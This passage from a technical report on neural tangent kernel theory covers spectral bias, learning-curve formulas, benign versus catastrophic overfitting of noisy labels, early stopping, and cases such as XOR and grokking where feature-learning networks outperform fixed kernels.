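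When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and the starting weights have no preferred direction, the kernel's eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine and cosine waves on a sphere. On a circle, they are ordinary sines and cosines. In the two-input example, the kernel has an eigenvalue of 0.101 for the constant function, 0.125 for waves that complete one cycle around the circle, 0.056 for two cycles, 0.0077 for four and 0.0031 for six. A wave with four cycles therefore takes about seven times as long to fit as one with two. Waves with an odd number of cycles above one have an eigenvalue of zero because this network has no biases.

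Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Implicit Bias of MSE Gradient Optimization in Underparameterized Neural Networks*, prove a version of spectral bias for the error over all inputs, not just the training inputs. They train both layers of two-layer networks that have a smooth nonlinearity and too few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. Learning the parts of the target with large eigenvalues also requires less width and fewer examples.

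Their proof also shows why a real network can follow the linear theory closely in some directions even if its kernel changes a little. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, these changes have an effect at most proportional to the largest change in the kernel matrix divided by λ, so directions with large eigenvalues are the least sensitive.

### How much a given number of examples teaches

Spectral bias concerns the order in which training fits a target. A related result describes how much of the target kernel regression recovers from n examples when training runs to the end. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived formulas for the average test error over random training sets. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler form. Without label noise or a penalty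 on large weights, one first finds the number c that satisfies

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + c)

The "learnability" of the i-th eigenfunction is Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + c). It is close to 1 if λᵢ is much larger than c and close to 0 if λᵢ is much smaller. If vᵢ is now the target's coefficient on that eigenfunction, the average test error is

n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ²

As n grows, c falls and more eigenfunctions become learnable. Simon and colleagues prove that the learnabilities add up to exactly n, so each new example raises the total by one. A kernel that makes some functions easier to learn must therefore make others harder, so no kernel is good for every target.

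The table applies the formula to the circle. Each target is a single wave, scaled so that always predicting zero gives a test error of 1.

| Cycles around the circle | Eigenvalue | Test error, 10 examples | Test error, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.003 | below 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.012 | below 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0077 | 0.31 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.0031 | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.0017 | 1.31 | 0.019 |

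Every entry describes an interpolant with zero training loss. With ten examples, the interpolant is almost perfect for the slow waves but worse than predicting zero for the eight-cycle wave. Simon and colleagues call the failure on the eight-cycle wave overfitting, even though the labels contain no noise. Ten points on a fast wave can look like samples from a mixture of slower waves, and kernel regression fits the slower ones. They derive a condition under which the first few examples make predictions worse. On this circle, the condition holds for every eigenfunction with an eigenvalue below about 0.048. For the eight-cycle wave, the problem disappears by 40 examples.

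In high dimensions, kernel regression learns a target function in stages as the number of examples grows. Bordelon and colleagues show that, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, there are about dᵏ/k! spherical harmonics of degree k, all with the same eigenvalue, and learning them takes on the order of dᵏ examples. In 30 dimensions, there are 30 harmonics of degree one and 464 of degree two, so a linear target takes far fewer examples than a quadratic one.

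Longer training does not necessarily increase the test error once the network has fitted its data. Simon and colleagues treat the length of training as the inverse of a penalty on large weights, following earlier work that found training longer has a similar effect to reducing the penalty. When the eigenvalues fall as a power law, they find that test and training error first fall together, and that once the model has fitted the training data, further training hardly changes the test error. They also find this pattern in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

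### How well the formulas predict experiments

Neither derivation of the test-error formula is rigorous, so the evidence for the formula comes largely from experiments. Simon and colleagues replace the kernel's features with independent Gaussian ones, and Bordelon and colleagues use two approximation methods that give the same result.

Bordelon and colleagues compared their predicted curves with kernel regression and trained networks. With 30-dimensional inputs, the theory matched the test error of a two-layer ReLU network with 10,000 neurons on targets of a single degree. It also matched a four-layer network with only 500 neurons per hidden layer. That network began to learn a degree-two target only after about 200 examples and never learned a degree-four target in the range tested. On 8,000 MNIST images, kernel regression and the corresponding network also agreed with the predicted curve.

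Simon and colleagues used networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons on circles, spheres, hypercubes and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They report good agreement between predictions and experiments in every case. In one of these experiments they reduced the width to as few as 20 neurons, and the predictions remained good.

These tests on images are limited because the researchers had to compute a large kernel matrix from the data and break it into its eigenvectors to find the eigenvalues. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) avoid this step by using only the covariance matrix of the images, which records how strongly the pixels vary together, and a breakdown of the target into Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian data.

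Their approximation gives each polynomial an eigenvalue equal to a constant that depends on its degree, times the variances of the directions it uses. If the images have a variance of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a quadratic function of the second direction has one-hundredth the eigenvalue of the same function of the first. Kernel regression therefore learns simple functions of high-variance directions before complicated functions or functions of low-variance directions.

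Karkada and colleagues prove the approximation only for Gaussian data and in two limiting cases of the kernel, but in experiments it predicted the learning curves of kernel regression on ImageNet, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-5m (a larger set of CIFAR-like images). Ordinary networks in the feature-learning regime also learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the predicted order, so the order is not unique to the linearised regime.

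The hypothesis's third claim, that the solution overfits, therefore does not hold in general when the labels contain no noise. Deterministic training in the linearised regime reaches an interpolant that can predict very well if most of the target lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues, and poorly if the target does not suit the kernel.

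## Fitting noisy labels: when it harms predictions

The accurate interpolants in the previous section were fit to clean labels. Real datasets usually contain some wrong labels, and a wide network that trains to zero loss fits those too. How much this harms predictions depends on the kernel, the input dimension and when training stops.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies training methods by their test error as the number of examples n grows without limit. The test labels are noisy too, so even the true rule has a positive test error, which is the lowest possible. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches this minimum. It is tempered if the test error settles at a higher value that is better than guessing for classification, or finite for regression. It is catastrophic if a classifier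 becomes as bad as guessing, or if the squared error of a regression grows without bound.

The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, is an example of the middle case. Suppose a clean rule determines the correct one of two labels, and 10% of all labels are then flipped at random. With enough data, the closest training example almost always has the same correct label as the new input. The prediction then disagrees with the new input's label if exactly one of the two labels is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, compared with 10% for the best possible rule. More data does not close this gap, because each prediction still depends on a single label. A majority vote among the 11 nearest examples would almost close it, since six or more of them have flipped labels only about 0.03% of the time, but the vote would no longer reproduce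 every training label.

For kernel regression, Mallinar and colleagues use the test-error formula from the previous section, with the variance σ² of the label noise added:

test error ≈ n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + σ²)

As n grows, the part that depends on the target vanishes, and the test error approaches σ² times the first factor. The learnabilities Lᵢ always add up to n. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall very fast, nearly every Lᵢ is close to 0 or 1, so the squares also add up to almost n and the factor becomes very large. If they fall very slowly, n is split among a huge number of tiny learnabilities, so the sum of squares is small and the factor stays near 1.

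Eigenvalues that follow a power law give an intermediate case, called tempered overfitting. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1, the squares add up to about (1 − 1/α)n and the factor approaches α, so exact fitting adds (α − 1)σ² to the best possible test error. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power law, and its overfitting is catastrophic.

The tangent kernel of a ReLU network follows a power law with α = 1 + 1/d for inputs on a d-dimensional sphere. According to the formula, noise adds σ²/d, which is half the noise variance on the surface of an ordinary ball (d = 2) and a tenth when d = 10. Other nonlinearities can give other outcomes, because almost any kernel on the sphere, including the Gaussian one, is the tangent kernel of some wide network. Training in the linearised regime can therefore overfit catastrophically too.

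Mallinar and colleagues simulated kernels whose eigenfunctions are independent Gaussian variables, as the formula assumes, and found test errors close to ασ². On real spheres, overfitting was tempered for Laplace kernels and catastrophic for Gaussian kernels, also as predicted.

### Why common kernels fail in a fixed dimension

Proofs show that fitting noisy labels exactly usually harms predictions when the input dimension stays fixed. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, studied the kernel e^(−c‖x − x′‖), where a larger c makes the kernel narrower. In their setting, each label is a smooth function of the input plus an error of +1 or −1. They prove for odd dimensions that, with probability approaching one, the interpolant's squared distance from the true function stays above a positive constant however many examples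 there are. This holds for all values of c at once, so choosing the width after seeing the data does not remove this error.

The proof compares the kernel's width with the spacing of the data. In d dimensions, n random points lie about n^(−1/d) apart. If the kernel is not much narrower than this, the interpolant cannot change abruptly between neighbouring points. The interpolant is wrong by 1 at every training input, so it is clearly wrong in a small ball around most of them. Each ball has a volume of order 1/n, and the number of balls is of order n, so together they fill a fixed share of the space. A much narrower kernel avoids this, but the interpolant then drops towards zero between the training points and misses the true function.

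Buchholz later extended the result to every fixed dimension and to a family of kernels whose function spaces are Sobolev spaces, which measure a function by the size of its derivatives. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) show that fitting noise can harm predictions even when the fit isn't exact. If a function's training error is below the noise variance σ² by a fixed fraction, and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's, then its excess error is at least a constant times σ². Gradient flow started from zero always satisfies the norm condition, so it becomes inconsistent as soon as it fits a fixed share of the noise.

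A second theorem by Haas and colleagues covers ReLU tangent kernels on a sphere of any fixed dimension d. It assumes that the label noise has variance at least σ² at every input, but the noise need not be Gaussian. If training lasts longer than about n^(1 + 1/d), with time measured for a loss averaged over the n examples, the average excess error over training sets stays above a constant times σ².

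Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with one-dimensional inputs and an initial output of zero. They proved that a wide enough network stays close to kernel regression at all inputs and all times simultaneously, whereas earlier proofs had covered one input at a time. They then showed that, for n equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1, after a time of order n² log n the network's output is within about √(log n)/n² of the straight segments that join the data points.

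Such a curve cannot average out noise. At a fraction u of the way from one input to the next, it weights the two neighbouring labels by 1 − u and u, so the noise contributes

σ²((1 − u)² + u²)

Averaged over u, this is 2σ²/3 for any number of examples. The approximate formula above gives σ² here, because the eigenvalues fall as 1/i². It therefore predicts the right kind of overfitting, but an amount that is 50% too high. Mallinar and colleagues say that researchers should check the Gaussian assumption for each kernel.

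Tempered overfitting also occurs outside the linearised regime. In *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Joshi, Vardi and Srebro (2024) study the smallest-weight two-layer network that fits noisy labels for one-dimensional inputs, which differs from the solution a fixed kernel selects. They prove that its overfitting is also tempered, with high probability, when error is measured by absolute rather than squared differences.

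Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, measures error on a scale from γ = 0, the ordinary squared error, towards γ = 1, the kernel's own norm. Larger values of γ give more weight to errors in rapidly varying parts of the function. Yang proves that interpolating noisy labels is inconsistent whenever γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the kernel. For Sobolev kernels on regular domains the threshold is zero, so any extra weight on rapid variation makes interpolation inconsistent. At γ = 0, the theorem shows only that the error cannot shrink like any positive power of 1/n, and does not rule out a slower decline.

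### Adding a spike to the kernel

All these proofs require that the interpolant is not much spikier than an ordinary kernel makes it. Haas and colleagues remove this restriction by adding a second, very narrow kernel to the first:

k(x, x′) = k_smooth(x, x′) + ρ k_spike(x, x′)

The spike equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and is almost zero at the distances between training inputs. On the training data it therefore adds ρ to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere. Between the training inputs, the interpolant is then nearly the same as

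f(x) = k_smooth(x, X)(H_smooth + ρI)⁻¹ y

This is kernel ridge regression, which penalizes the function's norm with strength ρ and does not fit the labels exactly. A narrow spike at each training input makes up the difference between this smoother function and the label.

In the four-point example at the start of the report, with labels 0, 1, 3 and 3, the kernel 1 + min(x, x′) gave straight segments joining the points and a test error of 0.17. Adding a very narrow spike of height ρ = 0.5 to the kernel gives a fitted function whose smooth part takes the values 0.30, 1.20, 2.51 and 2.84 at the four inputs. At x = 2, where the label is wrong, a spike of height 0.49 lifts the function to 3. The training loss is still zero, but the test error at the three midpoints falls to 0.07, about the same as that of the best straight line.

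Haas and colleagues get consistency by shrinking ρ slowly as n grows, while narrowing the spike faster than the distance between training inputs shrinks. The interpolant then approaches the true function for a very broad class of data distributions in any fixed dimension d. With a suitable ρ, its excess error also falls at the best possible rate, up to a factor of log² n. For a target with s > d/2 derivatives, that rate is n^(−s/(s + d/2)). With two-dimensional inputs and two derivatives, it is n^(−2/3).

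Adding a small, high-frequency sine wave to the network's nonlinearity produces the same kind of spike in its tangent kernel. Haas and colleagues added a wave with an amplitude of about 0.014 and a frequency of 100 radians per unit to the ReLU, then trained a network with 20,000 hidden neurons on 15 noisy points on a circle. The modified network fitted every label while its test error stayed close to the best possible, whereas the ordinary ReLU network's test error rose as it fitted the noise. Full-batch gradient descent was enough to get this result with the modified network, and SGD also trained it stably.

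Whether an exact fit does harm here therefore depends on the kernel rather than on the absence of randomness. For the fit to be harmless, the kernel has to be unusual and has to change with the size of the dataset. Mallinar and colleagues know of no standard kernel in a fixed dimension whose eigenvalues fall slowly enough for benign overfitting. Haas and colleagues caution that it is unclear how to design such nonlinearities for more complex architectures and data.

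### Why high dimension can make noise harmless

In high dimensions, ordinary kernels can already contain such a spike. Rakhlin and Zhai describe an earlier analysis by Liang and Rakhlin in which n and d grow together and the kernel's curvature acts as implicit regularisation. Ghorbani and colleagues, and Montanari and Zhong, have studied related effects in wide networks.

The two-layer ReLU network from the example with two inputs shows how this works. For inputs of length one, the series for its kernel begins

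K(x, x′) = ¼ x · x′ + (1/2π)(x · x′)² + …

and the remaining terms are higher even powers with smaller coefficients. If the two inputs are the same, the linear term is 1/4 and all the other terms together are also 1/4. Two independent random inputs in 1,000 dimensions are almost at right angles, with an inner product of typically about 0.03. The linear term is then about 0.008, and the others add up to only about 0.0002. The kernel matrix is therefore approximately

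H ≈ ¼ XXᵀ + ¼ I

where the rows of X are now the training inputs. The nonlinear part of the kernel has become a ridge penalty of 1/4 on a linear model. The network has too few examples to learn the quadratic and higher patterns that this part of the kernel represents, so it uses them to fit individual labels instead. Each training example gets its own narrow spike, which hardly affects predictions elsewhere.

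The formula of Mallinar and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion. The constant c sets the learnabilities Lᵢ, and every eigenvalue λᵢ far below c has Lᵢ ≈ λᵢ/c. The sum of these small terms enters the equation for c in the same way as an explicit ridge penalty equal to the sum of the small eigenvalues, which here is close to 1/4.

With 1,000 dimensions and 30,000 examples, exact fitting of noisy labels adds only about 5.6% of σ² to the test error. More than half of this is the usual error from estimating 1,000 linear coefficients from noisy data, and the rest comes mainly from the spikes overlapping slightly. With 10,000 dimensions and a million examples, the total falls to 1.8%. If the number of examples grows faster than d but slower than d², the harm from the noise vanishes in this approximation, so the overfitting is benign for a linear target. At these sample sizes, the model would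 learn almost nothing of a quadratic target, even from noiseless labels.

An artificial spike can also be wider in higher dimensions. In the construction of Haas and colleagues, its width can be roughly n^(−2/d), ignoring logarithms. For 1,000 examples, this is about 0.001 in two dimensions and 0.5 in twenty. A spike as wide as 0.5 is barely sharp, which helps explain why the same kernel can overfit harmfully on a line and almost harmlessly in many dimensions.

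### A disputed proof for trained ReLU networks

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024), in *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, aim to prove benign overfitting for finite networks trained by gradient flow. Their inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and labels lie between −1 and 1. They train only the first layer and initialize the neurons in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is zero. The width and the number of examples must be large, but the dimension only has to grow with their logarithms.

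The proof compares the trained network f̂ₜ with an imaginary network fₜ that starts from the same weights and trains on the whole population instead of a sample. If f* is the true function, the error satisfies

‖f̂ₜ − f*‖ ≤ ‖f̂ₜ − fₜ‖ + ‖fₜ − f*‖

The first term on the right is the estimation error, which comes from having only n examples. The second is the approximation error, which remains because training has lasted only for a time t. To reach an accuracy of ε, Park and colleagues choose enough eigenfunctions to represent the target almost completely. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue among them, they stop training at

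T = (2/λ) ln(2/ε)

They show that each of the two errors is then at most ε/2. For a linear target, λ is 1/(4d), so T is 8d ln(2/ε). λ has to be positive, although they describe the target as arbitrary apart from being bounded. As on the circle, this kernel has eigenvalue zero for every odd harmonic of degree three or more, so the theorem doesn't cover targets with a substantial component in those harmonics.

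A separate theorem states that the average training error at time t is at most e^(−t/(4d)), which would make it tiny at time T. Together, the two theorems would give benign overfitting, but the proof of the training error theorem contains an error. It requires the smallest eigenvalue of H to be at least n/(5d), which is greater than 1/2 because the assumptions make n much larger than d. But the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed the average of its diagonal entries, and every diagonal entry of H is 1/2. The mistake arises from the matrix XXᵀ, which has n rows but a rank of at most d. Its smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero when n is larger than d, but the proof uses a lower bound for its d nonzero eigenvalues.

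The error affects the conclusion as well as the proof. If the kernel stays constant and the labels contain independent noise of variance σ², the expected training error at time t is at least

σ² e^(−2t/n)

because the eigenvalues of H have an average of 1/2. For a linear target and ε = 0.1, T is about 24d. With 1,000 times as many examples as dimensions, at least 95% of the noise variance is still in the training error at that time. A network that stops there has not overfitted at all. If the bound on its prediction error is correct, it is a result about early stopping. That bound also needs a fresh check, since the proof for the estimation error builds on the part that contains the mistake.

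### Stopping early

Early stopping is the simplest way to limit the harm from noisy labels. It relies on the spectral bias described earlier. If the true pattern lies mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, the network learns most of the pattern before it fits much of the noise.

Stopping at time t has much the same effect as ridge regression with penalty ρ = 1/t. Early stopping fits a share 1 − e^(−λt) of a component with eigenvalue λ, and ridge regression fits a share λ/(λ + ρ). These shares are 9.5% and 9.1% when λt = 0.1, and nearly 100% and 91% when λt = 10.

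Lai and colleagues prove that if a wide network with one-dimensional inputs stops training at a time proportional to n^(2/3), its excess error falls as n^(−2/3). They assume that the target lies in the kernel's function space with a bounded norm, and no method can guarantee a better rate for such targets. For 1,000 examples, n^(2/3) is 100, while the time after which the network joins the data points, n² log n, is about 7 million. These figures omit constants, but they show that the network learns the pattern long before it fits all the noise.

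Mallinar and colleagues observed the same sequence in a ReLU network with four layers of 500 neurons. The correct output was always 1, and the labels included noise with a variance of 1. Training and test error first fell together, and the test error almost reached its best possible value. Once the training error dropped below the noise variance, the test error began to rise and eventually levelled off at a higher value. Larger image networks behaved similarly when they were trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs of house numbers and some labels were wrong. With early stopping, their error on clean test labels approached zero as the dataset grew. When they were trained to fit the labels exactly, this error settled at a level roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels.

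Some reported cases of benign overfitting may really be early stopping. Lai and colleagues point out that a classifier can label every training example correctly long before its loss reaches zero, and that many experiments stop at that earlier point. They trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 30% or 60% of the labels corrupted. With more corrupted labels, the network took longer to reach 100% training accuracy and passed the best stopping time by a wider margin. In a smaller experiment with clean labels, full training accuracy came at almost the best stopping time, so training to that point did little harm. These experiments support their explanation but don't show how many published results it covers.

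The best stopping time depends on the unknown target and noise, so practitioners usually choose it by monitoring error on held-out data. This does not rely on randomness in the training steps.

### Penalising distance from the start

Another deterministic remedy adds a penalty on how far the parameters move:

½ Σᵢ (uᵢ − yᵢ)² + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Hu, Li and Yu proposed this penalty for training on noisy labels. In the linearised regime, gradient descent on it converges to

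f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X)(H + ρI)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The formula is the same as for the interpolant in the previous section, except that H + ρI replaces H. If the starting function f₀ is zero, the result is exactly kernel ridge regression. Ordinary weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero instead of θ₀, so long training can move the network out of the region where its linear approximation is accurate.

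For the two inputs 60 degrees apart, H has eigenvalue 2/3 for equal labels and 1/3 for opposite ones. With ρ = 1/3, the labels (1, 1) produce outputs of 0.67 on both training inputs, and the labels (1, −1) produce 0.5 and −0.5. The penalty shrinks the difference between the outputs for two similar inputs more than their average, and noise in that difference tends to harm predictions most.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2025) connect this penalty to label noise in a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Suppose the true function is drawn from a Gaussian process with mean f₀ and covariance K, and each label adds independent Gaussian noise of variance ρ. The formula above then gives the average of all functions, weighted by their probability given the data. Fitting the labels exactly corresponds to assuming they contain no noise (ρ = 0). If they do contain noise, the penalty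 should equal the noise variance under this model.

Yang cites proofs that kernel ridge regression achieves the best possible convergence rates in a fixed dimension if the penalty ρ suits the sample size n. These rates hold for the ordinary squared error and for the stricter measures in which interpolation is inconsistent. But the penalty must not shrink too quickly as n grows. Haas and colleagues' theorem for ReLU tangent kernels on the sphere still implies inconsistency if the penalty, measured relative to the average loss, is at most of order n^(−(1 + 1/d)).

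Both remedies leave the training loss above zero by design. The harm from noisy labels comes from reaching a global minimum, whereas the hypothesis attributes it to getting stuck at a suboptimal one.

### Outcomes by dimension and stopping rule

In the table, d is the input dimension or, for a sphere, the dimension of its surface. "Exact fit" means training to zero loss.

| Dimension | Label noise | Stopping rule | Outcome |
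|---|---|---|---|
| One, equally spaced inputs | Gaussian | After a time of order n² log n | Excess error stays above a constant (Lai and colleagues) |
| One | Gaussian | At a time of order n^(2/3) | Excess error falls as n^(−2/3) (Lai and colleagues) |
| Fixed and odd, Laplace kernel | +1 or −1 | Exact fit | Inconsistent for every kernel width (Rakhlin and Zhai) |
| Fixed, ReLU tangent kernel on a sphere | Variance at least σ² | After a time of order n^(1 + 1/d) | Inconsistent on average (Haas and colleagues) |
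| Fixed, kernel with a narrow spike | Finite variance | Exact fit | Consistent (Haas and colleagues) |
| Fixed, ridge or distance penalty | Bounded or Gaussian | Full training with a well-chosen penalty | Best possible rates (Yang) |
| Growing, with n between d and d² | Constant variance | Exact fit | Benign for linear targets, by the approximate formula of Mallinar and colleagues |
| Growing at least as fast as log n | Bounded | At T = (2/λ) ln(2/ε) | Small prediction error stated, but the proof of overfitting fails (Park and colleagues) |

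## What a fixed kernel fails to learn from the same data

Even with clean labels, a linearised network can fit its training data exactly and still predict badly if its kernel does not suit the target. The kernel does not depend on the labels, so training cannot make it more sensitive to the parts of the input that matter. A network that learns features can make this adjustment, so on some problems it needs far fewer examples.

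### Counting examples and patterns

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, studied inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in d dimensions and kernels that depend only on the angle between two inputs. The NTK of an infinitely wide, fully connected network of any depth is such a kernel if the initial weights are independent Gaussians. When the number of examples is well above dᵏ and well below dᵏ⁺¹, kernel ridge regression with a small penalty learns only the best approximation to the target by a polynomial of degree k.

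The lower bound covers every function of the form Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), whatever the weights aᵢ, so no other way of using the kernel, such as early stopping or a different loss, would do better. Solutions with almost no training error already reach the best possible result for such a kernel. Fitting the data this closely is therefore harmless here, as in the high-dimensional cases of benign overfitting, and the error comes from the kernel.

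A count of dimensions explains the limit. As noted earlier, all N spherical harmonics of degree k have the same eigenvalue. A prediction combines n kernel functions, which span at most n dimensions. On average over training sets, it can therefore capture at most a share n/N of any one harmonic, and the remaining share of the squared error is at least

1 − n/N

This agrees with Simon and colleagues' rule that the learnabilities add up to n.

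In 100 dimensions there are 171,600 harmonics of degree three. With 10,000 examples, the kernel misses at least 94% of a cubic target such as x₁³ − 3x₁ (each coordinate scaled to variance 1), even though the target depends on only one coordinate.

The contrast is similar when the target is a single neuron, σ(w · x). Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues noted in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) that training a one-neuron network recovers this target from about d log d examples, while the kernel's error stays above a positive constant for any number of examples polynomial in d. That constant can be small. For a ReLU neuron in high dimensions, the best linear approximation leaves 27% of the variance unexplained and the best quadratic one leaves 3.3%, so a kernel with somewhat more than d² examples would already predict this target fairly well. The comparison also favours the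 network, which has the same form as the target.

In the 2019 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates, in 30 and 50 dimensions. A tangent model with random first-layer directions did no better than a constant prediction. When they instead pointed each first-layer weight vector along a coordinate axis and trained only the output weights, the error fell well below that level. Both models had fixed features, but the researchers used their knowledge of the target to choose the second set.

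### When the inputs reveal the relevant directions

Real inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, and this can help a kernel. In their 2020 paper, Ghorbani and colleagues considered targets that depend on only d₀ of the d directions, where the inputs vary r² times as much in those directions as in the rest. The kernel then behaves as if the dimension were

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

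and needs slightly more than d_effᵏ examples to learn the degree-k part of the target.

Suppose the input has 1,000 dimensions and the target depends on ten of them. If all directions vary equally, d_eff is 1,000 and the kernel needs on the order of a million examples to learn a quadratic target. If the ten relevant directions have 100 times the variance of the others, d_eff is 10 and the kernel needs on the order of a hundred. Most of the network's advantage then disappears because the kernel is most sensitive to the directions the target depends on.

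This theory predicts that kernels do worse when the variance is spread more evenly. To test this, the researchers added high-frequency noise to the training and test images in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The kernel methods matched a two-layer network on the original images but lost accuracy much faster than the network as the noise increased.

### A worked case with two useful coordinates

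Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Regularization Matters*, constructed a classification problem in which only the first two of d coordinates carry information:

| First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 or −1 | −1 |

The four combinations are equally likely, and every other coordinate is a random sign. The label equals |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLU neurons can compute exactly.

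With at most d² examples, the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network fails on this problem. Wei and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − d⁻⁵, every combination of the n kernel functions misclassifies at least a fixed share of new inputs. They compare this with a network of at least four neurons that minimises the logistic loss plus a very small penalty on the squared weights. Its error rate is at most of order

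√(d/n)

The network can therefore reach any fixed accuracy with a number of examples proportional to d. At n = d², where the kernel still has a constant error, the bound on the network's error is 1/√d, ignoring constants, which is 10% for d = 100 and 1% for d = 10,000.

The inner products between inputs show why the kernel has difficulty. The first two coordinates contribute +1 or −1, equally often, to the inner product of two inputs with the same label, and 0 if the labels differ. The average inner product is zero either way, so the linear part of the kernel is useless. For d = 100, the squared inner product averages 99 for equal labels and 98 for different ones, but the 98 random signs make it vary by about 138 from one pair to the next. A simple classifier that adds up the training labels, weighted by these squares, would need about 76,000 examples before the difference between the labels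 was as large as the random variation. Kernel regression combines the examples more efficiently, but the theorem shows that it still needs more than d² examples.

Both methods can classify all the training examples correctly, so the kernel's solution is suboptimal in prediction but not in training. However, the theorem is about the best penalised network and does not show that ordinary gradient descent finds it. Wei and colleagues prove separately that a noisy form of gradient descent finds a global minimum of the penalised loss for infinitely wide two-layer networks, but the proof requires smoothness conditions that the ReLU does not meet.

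### Learning XOR with large steps

In *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025) prove that training can find the useful coordinates in a closely related problem. Each input is a list of d random signs, and the label is the product of the first two, x₁x₂. This is the XOR function. The label depends on whether the two signs agree, and either sign alone gives no information about it.

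In 1,000 dimensions there are 499,500 products of two distinct coordinates. A kernel that treats all coordinates alike gives these products the same eigenvalue, so with 10,000 examples it captures at most 2% of the target on average. In d dimensions, existing guarantees for the linearised regime require about d² examples and d² training steps.

Taheri and colleagues use a network with quadratic neurons:

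f(x) = (1/2m) Σᵢ aᵢ (wᵢ · x)²

Half of the output signs aᵢ are +1 and half are −1, and they stay fixed. The loss is −y f(x), and the step size equals the width m. Let u and v be one neuron's weights on the first two coordinates. Averaged over all possible inputs, a training step changes them to

u + v and v + u, if the output sign is +1

u − v and v − u, if the output sign is −1

and leaves the neuron's other weights unchanged. For a neuron with output sign +1, the two weights become equal after one step and then double at every further step. The neuron therefore becomes sensitive to x₁ + x₂, which is nonzero only when the label is +1. A neuron with output sign −1 becomes sensitive to x₁ − x₂ in the same way, which is nonzero only when the label is −1.

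In 1,000 dimensions, the typical size of u grows from 0.03 to about 23 in ten steps, while the combined contribution of the other 998 coordinates stays near 1. Changes this large take the network far outside the linearised regime. The calculation averages over all inputs, so these changes do not depend on sampling noise. In the proof, the useful weights have to outgrow the disturbance from sampling noise.

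Test accuracy provably approaches 100% after log d steps if each step uses at least d log¹⁴ d new examples. The width can stay constant as d grows, but the bound on the failure probability depends on it, and is about 29% with 20 neurons. The factor log¹⁴ d is enormous at realistic dimensions. In the experiments, though, networks of 20 neurons reached almost zero test error with only 3d or 6d examples per step.

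### Grokking

These comparisons involve different solutions to the same problem. In grokking, a single network moves from one solution to the other. It fits its training data early but starts to predict well on new data only much later. Power and colleagues discovered this in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks such as modular addition, where the network must predict the remainder when a + b is divided by a number p.

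Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, reproduced it with p = 97 and 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs as training data. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons by full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.002 and weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance. After roughly ten times as many steps, test accuracy suddenly rose to 100%.

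The count of dimensions predicts the early failure for a fixed kernel. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, with a one in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. The kernel between two pairs therefore depends only on whether they share their first number, their second number, both or neither. It contains no information about the order of the numbers, so renaming them leaves it unchanged.

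For each possible answer, the table marking the pairs with that answer has a single 1 in every row and column. Subtracting the average makes the rows and columns sum to zero. There are 96² = 9,216 independent patterns of this kind, all with the same kernel eigenvalue. With 3,764 training pairs, the kernel of an infinitely wide network captures at most 41% of such a pattern on average. An exact fit has no error on the training pairs, which are 40% of all pairs, so its squared error on the other pairs is at most about 1% lower than if the network gave all 97 answers equal weight.

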